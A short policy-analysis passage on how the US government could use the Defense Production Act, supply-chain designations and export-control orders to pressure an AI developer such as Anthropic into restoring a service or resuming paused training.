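The softer forms of pressure may work only because the government can threaten something worse. Hegseth mentioned the Defense Production Act and the supply-chain designation in the same meeting, and the Commerce Department later made Anthropic restrict two models within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called that order an escalation in the use of export controls. A developer that has seen this is more likely to believe an official who hints at another order.

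The Defense Production Act probably applies more easily to existing products than to new ones. Threatening to invoke it could therefore help officials restore a withdrawn service, but it would add less to their pressure on a developer that has stopped training.

If the developer resumes because it fears an order, the government has ended the pause without issuing one. Some developers might prefer to stay paused until they receive an order, because they could then challenge it in court and, if they lost, tell their staff and customers that the law required them to resume.
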